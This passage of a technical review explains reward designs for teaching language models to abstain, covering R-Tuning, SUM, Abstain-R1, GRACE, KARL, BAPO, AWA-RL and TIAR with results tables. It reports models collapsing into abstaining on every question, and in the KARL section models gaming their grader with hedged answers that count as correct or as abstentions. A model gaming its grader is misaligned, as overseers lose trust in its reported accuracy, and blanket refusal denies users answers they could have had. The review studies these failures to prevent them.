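If the model can tell that a question is answerable, s is 0 and the reward is the same as the binary reward, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, even when q is 0.01. Labelling only unanswerable questions therefore gives a model no reason to abstain on answerable questions it doesn't know the answer to. Those questions need separate labels, which have to come from testing the model.

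### Labels from testing the model

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, then trained the model to imitate the resulting text. This was supervised learning, with no reward. In a variant, they sampled ten answers to each question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. The variant can sort questions without reference answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as certain, and half the questions are marked as unsure however much the model knows.

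For their supervised baselines, Wei and colleagues used the stricter labels described earlier, which require 256 failed attempts. The number of attempts changes what the label means, because if each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k.

| Attempts | Chance of the label at q = 0.01 | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
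| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With a single attempt per question, half of the questions that the model gets right half the time are labelled unanswerable. With 256 attempts, a question that the model gets right once in a hundred tries usually counts as known, although at an error penalty of 1 the model should abstain on it. The strict rule then works like a break-even confidence of about 0.003. A designer who runs 256 attempts could instead use the share that succeed to estimate the model's success rate q, and label every question whose q falls below the intended threshold t.

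*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) illustrates how labelling questions from one attempt can lead a model to mark correct answers "I don't know". Its own supervised method samples five answers to each question, adds the marker only if none is correct, and uses the share of correct ones to weight each training example. On SciQ (science questions), a model trained in the R-Tuning style, with labels from one attempt, attached the marker to 44% of its correct answers, compared with 4% for the five-sample method. On MedQA (medical questions), the figures were 75% and 22%. The two methods also weight their examples differently, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

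The rule for checking answers also affects which questions are labelled unanswerable. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* required an exact match with the reference, 40% of the SciQ questions had no correct answer in five attempts. With a language model as judge, only 14% had none. In a check of 500 responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator at least 93% of the time, while exact matching agreed 63% to 71% of the time. Exact matching therefore turns many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference into training examples for abstaining.

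Even an accurate label of this kind can become outdated, as Wei and colleagues suspected theirs did. As the model improves, it can answer some questions that it used to fail, but the label still rewards abstaining on them. One remedy, discussed in the next section, is to re-estimate the labels during training.

Supervised training on such labels can also remove more correct answers than wrong ones. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 256-attempt labels and tested it on CRAG without retrieval, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, but correct ones fell from 40.1% to 25.8%. The model lost almost three correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. The ternary reward, without any such labels, removed far more wrong answers and reduced correct ones by only 1.4 points.

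### Labels from editing solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made unanswerable questions by spoiling answerable ones. They gave competition mathematics problems to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked it to make one of five edits:

- delete a key condition
- make a key condition vague
- introduce an unrealistic condition
- ask about something that the problem never mentions
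- delete the question itself

The model could choose the edit that suited the problem or make none. The resulting dataset is called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math).

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number, which is 7. The edited version omits "starting with 1". The answer 7 still works if the list runs from 1 to 69, but 37 also works if it runs from 27 to 44. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

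If an edited problem is correctly labelled unanswerable, the label stays correct however much the model learns, because the problem lacks a condition needed to solve it. But the label can be wrong from the start. Shi and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 300 edits and judged 87% of o3-mini's to be correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, many of which left the problem answerable or obviously broken. If an edited problem is still solvable, the model receives a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for solving it.

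Ouyang's *TreeCut* uses a program to generate word problems for testing models. The program represents each problem as a tree of conditions and removes one that the answer depends on. This makes the problem unanswerable by construction, so its label needs less checking. The method is limited to problems that a program can write, whereas a language model can edit existing competition problems.

#### Ordinary training and a 10% mixture

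Shi and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems using proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. In every prompt, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Training on answerable problems alone reduced abstention on unanswerable ones in all four models. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems that people have labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

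They then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and used the simple labelled reward described above. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The accuracy column shows the unweighted average across five sets of answerable problems.

| Model | Abstained on SUM test problems (%) | Abstained on UMWP (%) | Accuracy on answerable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
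| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems and lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model lost two points but hardly learned to abstain. Abstention also rose on factual questions, as discussed later with unfamiliar kinds of question.

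The loss of accuracy was uneven. Three of the four models lost nothing on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a 2023 competition. The break-even rule suggests one reason accuracy might fall more on harder problems. The value of s above which abstaining has the higher expected reward drops from 0.47 when q is 0.9 to 0.09 when q is 0.1. On a hard problem, even a small estimated probability that something is missing is therefore enough to make the model abstain. The accuracy figures can't confirm this explanation, because they count unwarranted abstentions and wrong answers the same way.

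#### The share of unanswerable questions

Early in training, a model may be unable to tell edited problems from intact ones. If a share m of the questions is unanswerable, abstaining on everything earns an average reward of m, and answering everything earns (1 − m)q. Abstaining on everything therefore earns more when q is below m/(1 − m). The table lists this limit alongside the approximate abstention rates that Shi and colleagues report, averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions.

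| Share of unanswerable questions in training | Blanket abstention wins if q is below | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | under 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 80 | 15 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 95 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 95 | 95 |

Making 1% of the training data unanswerable problems had little effect on any of the four models. A 10% share was enough to teach Qwen2.5-7B to abstain, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30%. Going from 30% to 50% added almost nothing to abstention in either model. At 50%, accuracy on answerable problems was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, down from 55% with no unanswerable problems, and 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, down from 36%.

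None of the four models collapsed at 50%, presumably because they learned to recognise the edited problems. But training on TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, did collapse at 50%, as a later section describes. With this reward, it is safer to start at about 10% and raise the share only if abstention on unanswerable questions stays low.

### Abstain-R1: paying for an explanation

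Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain on unanswerable questions and to explain what was missing, because a bare "I don't know" does not help the user fix the question.

In the first of two training stages, the model imitated 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written for questions from AbstentionBench, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and ethics. When a question was unanswerable, DeepSeek-V3 abstained and then named the missing information or asked for it. The second stage used GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with the following rewards.

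| Response | Answerable question | Question labelled unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention without an accepted explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| Abstention with an accepted explanation | −1 | 1 |

Every response in the required format also earns 1 point, which does not affect the choice between answering and abstaining. A small checking model compares the explanation with a reference and accepts or rejects it.

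Unlike an error penalty, this reward scores abstention below a wrong answer on answerable questions. A model that recognises a question as answerable therefore does best by guessing, however little it knows. The method teaches the model to abstain on questions with something missing or false in them, but discourages abstention on questions that are merely too hard for it.

#### Why the explanation matters

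Suppose 30% of the questions are unanswerable and a model replies "I don't know" to everything. If a bare abstention earned the full 1 point on unanswerable questions and 0 on the others, the model would average 0.30 points per question. Always answering earns an average of 0.7q, where q is the model's accuracy on answerable questions, so blanket abstention would score higher for any model with q below 0.43. If a bare abstention earns only 0.3 points, blanket abstention averages 0.09 and scores higher only when q is below 0.13. The remaining 0.7 points are hard to earn with a stock phrase, because the explanation has to identify what is missing from that particular problem. The penalty of 1 for abstaining on answerable questions lowers the average for bare blanket abstention to −0.61.

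The explanation also raises the certainty the model needs before it abstains. Suppose its q is 0.5 if the question is answerable. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when s is above 0.6 if the explanation is sure to pass the check, but only when s is above 0.83 if it is sure to fail.

#### Results on familiar kinds of question

Liang and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions from the same AbstentionBench sources as the supervised examples, plus the SUM test set. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the explanations. The first three columns of figures cover answerable questions and the last two cover unanswerable ones. "Wrong" covers every response that was neither correct nor an abstention.

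| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Abstained on unanswerable (%) | With an accepted explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| – without reinforcement learning | 55.4 | 27.3 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
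| – without the supervised start | 53.3 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| – without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| – without the reward for explanations | 55.9 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| – without the penalty for unwarranted abstention | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but was much less accurate on the answerable ones. Prompting alone achieved much of the improvement over the untrained model. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, gave an accepted explanation for 60%, and answered 71% of the answerable questions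 correctly.

Liang and colleagues' ablations, which removed one ingredient at a time, show that the supervised start taught the model to explain. Without it, the model abstained about as often on unanswerable questions but gave an accepted explanation for only 8.5% of them. The checker used in training was strict. In a sample of 174 explanations on SUM, it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted. This strictness made successful explanations rare, and a model that seldom produces one by chance gets little reward to learn from.

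When trained without unanswerable questions, the model became much more accurate on answerable ones but almost stopped abstaining. Adding unanswerable questions to the training lowered the share of answerable questions it got right by 10.3 points and the share it got wrong by 9.6 points. With an error penalty of 1, the two models score almost the same on answerable questions, 34.8 per hundred with the added questions and 35.5 without, so the benefit of adding them is almost entirely in how the model handles unanswerable questions.

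The penalty for unwarranted abstention had the clearest effect on caution. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced abstention on answerable questions from 36.2% to 22.8%, and raising it to 1 reduced abstention further to 20.4%. Wrong answers rose from 17.7% to 20.1% and then 22.4%. The model abstained slightly more on answerable questions with the reward for explanations (20.4%) than without it (17.2%), although the arithmetic suggests that this reward should reduce abstention. Perhaps the penalty had already made blanket abstention a poor way to earn reward.

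Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the reinforcement stage with more supervised training, using responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written for the same problems. The resulting model abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, but also on 24.1% of answerable ones, and its share of correct answers fell to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance and did not need a stronger model to write solutions. The comparison may slightly favour Abstain-R1, because they chose which version of the supervised model to start from based on its results on the SUM part of the test.

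### When the evidence is missing from the documents

Many systems answer from documents that a search program retrieves. A question can then be answerable in general but not from the documents supplied. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) withheld the evidence during training to teach models to recognise this situation.

GRACE started with questions for which annotators had marked the supporting passages, and used each of several search methods to collect five passages per question. Half of the resulting examples included the supporting passages. In the other half, related but unhelpful passages replaced them. The model had to either quote the evidence and answer, or state that the evidence was insufficient. In the latter case it could still offer an answer from memory with a warning, so "abstention" in GRACE does not always mean withholding an answer.

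The reward has three steps, and a response that fails one step earns nothing from the later ones. A response in the required format earns 0.5, and correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient earns another 1. If the evidence is sufficient, the model earns further credit according to how closely its quotation and answer match the references. The model earns nothing for answering from memory.

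An even split is less risky with this structure than with the SUM reward. A model that can't tell the two halves apart is equally likely to earn the 1 point whether it judges the evidence sufficient or insufficient, but it can earn the extra credit only by judging it sufficient. Declaring every set of documents insufficient is therefore never the better policy.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA. "Correct" is measured on questions with sufficient evidence, and "flagged" on questions without it.

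| Training | QASPER: correct (%) | QASPER: flagged (%) | HotpotQA: correct (%) | HotpotQA: flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with no reward for flagging | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| Supervised, on the GRACE examples | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

In the second row, as Shi and colleagues found in mathematics, reinforcement learning with no reward for abstaining made the model less likely to detect missing information. GRACE reversed this on both sets, but its correct answers on QASPER fell by 4.5 points. Its gain over the untrained model on HotpotQA was small. Zhao and colleagues highlight a rise in exact matches there from 18% to 65%, but correct answers rose by only two points when judged by a language model, so most of the change was in wording.

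On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead became less cautious. Before training, it flagged 89% of the questions with missing evidence but answered only 27% of the others correctly. After GRACE, it flagged 45% and answered 89% of the others correctly. The training corrected its excessive caution, but the model then missed more than half of the cases the method was meant to catch. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

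### Cues that give an unanswerable question away

A model can earn the reward for abstaining without checking whether a question is answerable if the questions labelled unanswerable look different from the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe how this could happen with the simplest way of building their data, where half the questions are paired with only the supporting passages and the other half with randomly chosen distracting ones. The model could then learn to flag any documents that seem off-topic. In their ablation on HotpotQA, a model trained on such data flagged 59.8% of the questions with missing evidence, compared with 66.2% for GRACE, a difference of only 13 questions out of 204. The models differed much more in how well they quoted their evidence, with a match score of 45 compared with 70 for GRACE.

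Another shortcut for making unanswerable examples is to delete the passage. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two language models to predict whether a passage answers a question. Some classifiers were trained on unanswerable examples that kept the original passage, which was related but unhelpful, and others on examples that replaced it with a blank. Both kinds were tested on questions with their passages in place. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, the classifiers trained with the passages scored an answerable question above an unanswerable one 94.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 93.4% for Gemma-2-9B-it. Training with blanks lowered these figures to 92.3% and 90.4%. Adjusting the threshold can't close this gap, because it doesn't change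 the order of the scores. The size of the effect may differ for models trained by reinforcement learning, which the study didn't test.

Edited mathematics problems can contain cues too. Shi and colleagues point out that adding an unrealistic condition to a question about a clock may produce a time such as 25:15, which a model can reject without any reasoning, so they let o3-mini decline to edit a problem. A model might also learn to recognise o3-mini's style, because o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems in SUM but not the intact ones. The three larger models also had high abstention rates on UMWP, whose problems o3-mini did not edit, which suggests that they weren't relying on its style. They could still have relied on cues that the two datasets share, such as a problem having too few numbers.

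A developer can look for such cues before training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to predict answerability from the question alone and, separately, from only the number of words in the question and passage. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents, even the word-count classifier did better when its unanswerable training examples kept their passages, so comparing the question with the text could not explain all of the benefit. If a classifier this simple can identify the questions labelled unanswerable, a language model can learn to abstain on them using the same cues.

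## Adjusting the abstention reward to what the model can answer

A fixed reward for abstaining can teach a model to decline questions it could have answered, and in some runs to decline every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, without retrieval, using TruthRL's ternary reward. Abstention rose quickly in the early steps, and the share of correct answers fell. When each update used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on all of them, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Runs with 128 or 256 questions per update were more stable but also lost accuracy early on.

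Several methods try to prevent this by making the incentive to abstain depend on how well the model does on each question.

### Why a fixed reward can lead to collapse

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from two models that had not yet had this training. They sorted each group of eight by whether it contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model learns nothing from a group with only one kind of response, and a group with only right and wrong answers has no abstention to reinforce. The three remaining kinds of group combine abstentions with right answers, wrong answers or both.

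| The group contains | Abstention's advantage under TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers and abstentions | Always positive |
| Correct answers and abstentions | Always negative |
| All three | Positive if wrong answers outnumber correct ones |

Groups of wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of the three. They push the model toward abstaining whenever an abstention earns even slightly more than a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that these groups drive the model into an "abstention trap" before it has had a chance to find correct answers.

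A model should learn to abstain on a question it always gets wrong. The harm comes from the effect of this training on other questions, which share the same parameters. Che and colleagues isolated this effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with an error penalty on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, even though the model was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to respond. When they removed the rewards for the harder questions from the updates, the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three pairs of runs. The test was demanding because they had chosen the mixture so that answering everything would lose reward on average.

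Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar effect in two models that judge whether a program contains a bug. They rewarded the models for bug reports that came with a working counterexample. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was initially three times the reward for calling a program correct, the models ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy.

The model's average accuracy also matters. Before training, the Llama model was right on 38.7% of Natural Questions and wrong on 55.3%, so at an error penalty of 1 it would have earned more by abstaining on every question. On CRAG with retrieved pages, where TruthRL did not collapse, the same model was right slightly more often than it was wrong. Che and colleagues suggest that such training data may explain why TruthRL and TIAR avoided collapse.

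Low accuracy can't explain every case, however. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.05, abstaining should have a higher expected reward than answering only when q is below 0.05. But the agent abstained on 99.9% of the test questions and answered none correctly. With no reward for abstaining, it answered 49.3% correctly.

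One possible explanation is GRPO's normalisation. In a group of 16 with 15 wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. The result that Che and colleagues proved implies that once answers have become rare, the effective break-even confidence is 0.5 instead of 0.05. Zhang, Fan and colleagues add that declining is much easier for an agent than completing a multi-step search.

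The agent's starting point made a large difference, both to how it responded to the abstention reward and to the effect of unanswerable training questions. When the agent first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model (a cold start), it did not collapse even with an abstention reward of 0.2. It answered 48.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 23.9%. In training with 30% unanswerable questions and a binary reward, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 52% of test questions, compared with 2% for the cold-started agent.

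Group composition explains how a collapse starts. The model then stays collapsed because gradients fade as answers become rare. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) addresses the fading gradients by changing the training objective, as the next section describes.

### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

KARL uses the group of eight responses to a question to judge whether the model can answer it. If at least one response is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and penalises abstaining. If none is correct, abstaining earns the full reward.

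| Response | At least one response is correct | No response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | 1 |

Unlike labels fixed before training, this judgement changes as the model learns. But groups made up of wrong answers and abstentions still push the model toward abstaining, so Gao and colleagues split training into two stages.

1. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a binary reward, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half of the questions use the KARL rule, which keeps some abstention alive.
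2. In the second half of training, all questions use the KARL rule, which turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions.

#### The threshold that the rule implies

Gao and colleagues do not give a break-even confidence for their rule, but a short calculation from the rewards produces one. Suppose the other seven responses in the group are all attempts, each with probability q of being correct. An answer earns 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven attempts fail, which has probability (1 − q)^7, and −1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when

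q < (1 − q)^7,

which means when q is below about 0.20. This is much lower than the threshold of 0.5 under TruthRL's reward.

The threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts are then available to show that the question is solvable.

| Attempts among the other seven responses | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 |

For a question with q = 0.4, if the other seven responses are all attempts, an abstention earns the reward only 3% of the time, so answering is better. If only one of them is an attempt, an abstention earns the reward 60% of the time, so abstaining is better. Whether the model learns to answer the question can therefore depend on how often it was already abstaining on it. This calculation compares expected rewards without GRPO's normalisation, but it suggests why the rule needs a first stage that keeps the model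 answering.

#### Results on Natural Questions

Gao and colleagues trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and tested them on its validation set.

| Model and training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Selective risk (%) | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 59 | −16.6 |
| – binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 44 | 12.6 |
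| – fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 25 | 23.4 |
| – KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 28 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | 66 | −21.5 |
| – binary reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 63 | −26.0 |
| – fixed ternary reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 30 | 6.8 |
| – KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 48 | 2.1 |

KARL raised the Llama model's correct answers by 4 points over the untrained model and cut its wrong answers by more than two-thirds. Compared with the fixed reward, it gave 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, which is a net gain if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The binary reward is better still if that ratio is below 0.5, so KARL is the best of the three when the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5.

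For Qwen, the range is lower, from about 0.3 to 0.75. At a penalty of 1, the fixed reward scores higher than KARL, although it makes the model abstain on 83% of questions. KARL ranks first for both models on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, but that score weights coverage heavily. It also ranks the untrained Qwen model, which was wrong on 44.5% of questions, above the fixed-reward model, which was wrong on 5.1%. A later section covers KARL's results on other datasets.

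#### What the two stages contribute

Gao and colleagues varied how much of the Llama model's training they gave to the first stage.

| Share of training in the first stage | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| 25% | 40.6 | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.1 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| 75% | 43.9 | 24.0 | 32.1 | 19.9 |
| 100% | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 19.2 |

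Without a first stage, the KARL rule gave almost the same result as the fixed ternary reward, scoring 22.0 compared with 23.4. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the order of training than from the rule. When the first stage used only the binary reward, it removed abstention so completely that the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The final model answered every question and got 44.5% of them wrong.

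A larger group gives the model more attempts to show that a question is solvable. By the same calculation as before, the break-even confidence is about 0.32 for groups of 4, 0.20 for groups of 8 and 0.13 for groups of 16. Abstention fell as expected from 56.8% with groups of 4 to 40.6% with groups of 8, but it did not fall further with groups of 16, where it was 42.2%. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor result with groups of 4, which is that the rule often treats a solvable question as unknown when there are so few samples.

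The training questions also need to include some that the model can't answer. When KARL was trained on questions that the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, the resulting model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and was wrong on 51%. Training on questions that the untrained model got right only about 10% of the time gave results close to those in the main experiment.

Gao and colleagues also found that the model could exploit the grader, a language model that sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining. Training produced ambiguous responses that contained an answer but also expressed doubt. The grader could count such a response as correct if the answer was right and as an abstention if it was wrong. To prevent this, they first searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining responses to the grader.

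#### The same rule in a search agent

The rule was not enough by itself in an earlier method, *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained search agents on questions that require several facts. *BAPO* gave a reward of 0.5 for an abstention only if no response in the group was correct, but the agents still learned to abstain instead of searching for difficult answers.

Their solution was to switch the abstention reward on and off. Early in training, it is off unless abstentions drop below 5% of responses. Once accuracy on a validation set has stalled for five steps, the reward is turned on for most questions. It stays off for questions where the number of different answers is at least half the number of responses, because the agent may still be exploring. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four question sets, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

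| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 0 | 54.9 |
| Always 0.5 | 30.6 | 53.1 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 if no response is correct | 37.8 | 35.2 | 27.0 |
| The same, with switching | 44.8 | 16.8 | 38.4 |

The conditional rule reduced abstention from 53.1% to 35.2%. Switching then halved the remaining abstention and brought correct answers almost back to the level of ordinary training. An agent trained only for accuracy failed about three-quarters of the questions that the final agent declined.

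Liu and colleagues call the agent with the fixed reward extremely over-conservative, but a reward of 0.5 on this scale makes abstaining the better choice whenever q is below 0.5, and without abstention the agent was right on only 45% of questions. At an error penalty of 1, the fixed reward gives the highest score in the table, 14.3, compared with 6.4 for the full method. The full method scores higher than the fixed reward only when the penalty is below about 0.64.

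### AWA-RL: paying more for abstaining on harder questions

Zhang, Fan and colleagues responded to their agent's collapse with abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, but the reward for abstaining varies by question and changes during training. AWA-RL calculates the abstention reward in three steps.

1. Before this training begins, a version of the agent that never learned to abstain attempts each training question several times. Its success rate, p, estimates how likely the agent is to answer correctly. Any estimate below 0.05 becomes 0.05, so that the agent still has a reason to try very hard questions.
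2. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstaining less attractive. For a question with p = 0.3, the reward is 0.7 when γ is 1 and 0.21 when γ is 0.2.
3. During training, a correction compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the average base reward, which serves as the expected share. If the agent abstains too often, the correction lowers the reward toward −1. If it abstains too rarely, the correction raises the reward toward 1.

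Suppose the model is expected to abstain 30% of the time but abstains 65% of the time, which is halfway from 30% to 100%. The correction moves the abstention reward halfway from its base value to −1, so a base reward of 0.2 becomes −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. To avoid reacting to chance variation, AWA-RL smooths the difference over several steps and adjusts the reward only in increments. The correction has to work early, because a model that abstains every time no longer learns.

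#### What the setting does to the threshold

Zhang, Fan and colleagues argue that the agent will answer when p^γ is greater than 1 − p^γ. This treats p^γ as the expected reward for answering, but that reward is q. If p is an accurate estimate of q and the correction is zero, answering has the higher expected reward when q + q^γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1 the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5, the same as for a fixed reward of 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining is twice as large, which strengthens the incentive to answer above the threshold and to abstain below it. Lower values of γ lower the threshold, to about 0.25 at γ = 0.2, which they report as the best setting.

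The next table shows this threshold alongside the average results on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| γ | Break-even confidence | From scratch: correct / wrong / abstained | Cold start: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 32.2 / 31.8 / 36.0 | 45.8 / 15.9 / 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 38.1 / 22.4 / 39.5 | 48.4 / 21.0 / 30.6 |
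| 0.25 | 0.28 | 44.1 / 29.0 / 26.9 | 50.9 / 26.6 / 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 48.7 / 40.9 / 10.4 | 54.5 / 33.0 / 12.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |

AWA-RL prevented the collapse at every setting in agents trained from scratch. It also gave fairly good control. After a cold start, each reduction in γ lowered abstention and raised both correct and wrong answers. The results were less orderly when training from scratch, where the agent gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5.

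AWA-RL's benefit over a fixed reward was smaller after a cold start, because the fixed reward no longer caused a collapse. At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL gave 52.9% correct and 27.9% wrong answers, compared with 48.8% and 27.3% for a fixed reward of 0.2. The benefit almost disappears at an error penalty of 1, where the best AWA-RL setting scores 29.9 and the best fixed reward, 0.6, scores 29.7. At a penalty of 3, the best fixed reward scores higher.

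AWA-RL has to test the agent on every training question in advance, and the estimates of p don't change as the agent improves. The correction adjusts the overall amount of abstention in a batch, but it doesn't identify which questions have become easier.

### TIAR: changing the advantage instead of the reward

*TIAR* estimates the model's success rate on each question during training, from the same group of responses that GRPO uses. Let p be the share of correct answers among the attempts in a group, ignoring abstentions. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average. *TIAR* argues that the reward for abstaining should be the expected loss it avoids from wrong answers minus the expected gain it gives up from right ones, which is 1 − 2p. Abstaining would then earn 1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all did.

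As with TruthRL's reward, abstaining earns more than answering when p is below 0.5, since 1 − 2p is then greater than 2p − 1. The gap between the rewards for answering and abstaining is 2(2p − 1), twice as large as with a fixed abstention reward of 0, because the value of attempting an answer in effect enters twice, once in the reward for answering and once, with the opposite sign, in the reward for abstaining. This reward is also the AWA-RL reward at γ = 1 on a different scale, since doubling the rewards 1, 1 − p and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 1, 1 − 2p and −1.

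#### The coupling problem

Using 1 − 2p as the reward for abstaining in GRPO also changes the advantages of right and wrong answers, because the reward enters the group's mean and standard deviation. TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding k(1 − 2p) to the advantage of each abstention, where k sets the strength of the adjustment.

For example, if a group has one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, the success rate among attempts, p, is 0.25, so 1 − 2p is 0.5.

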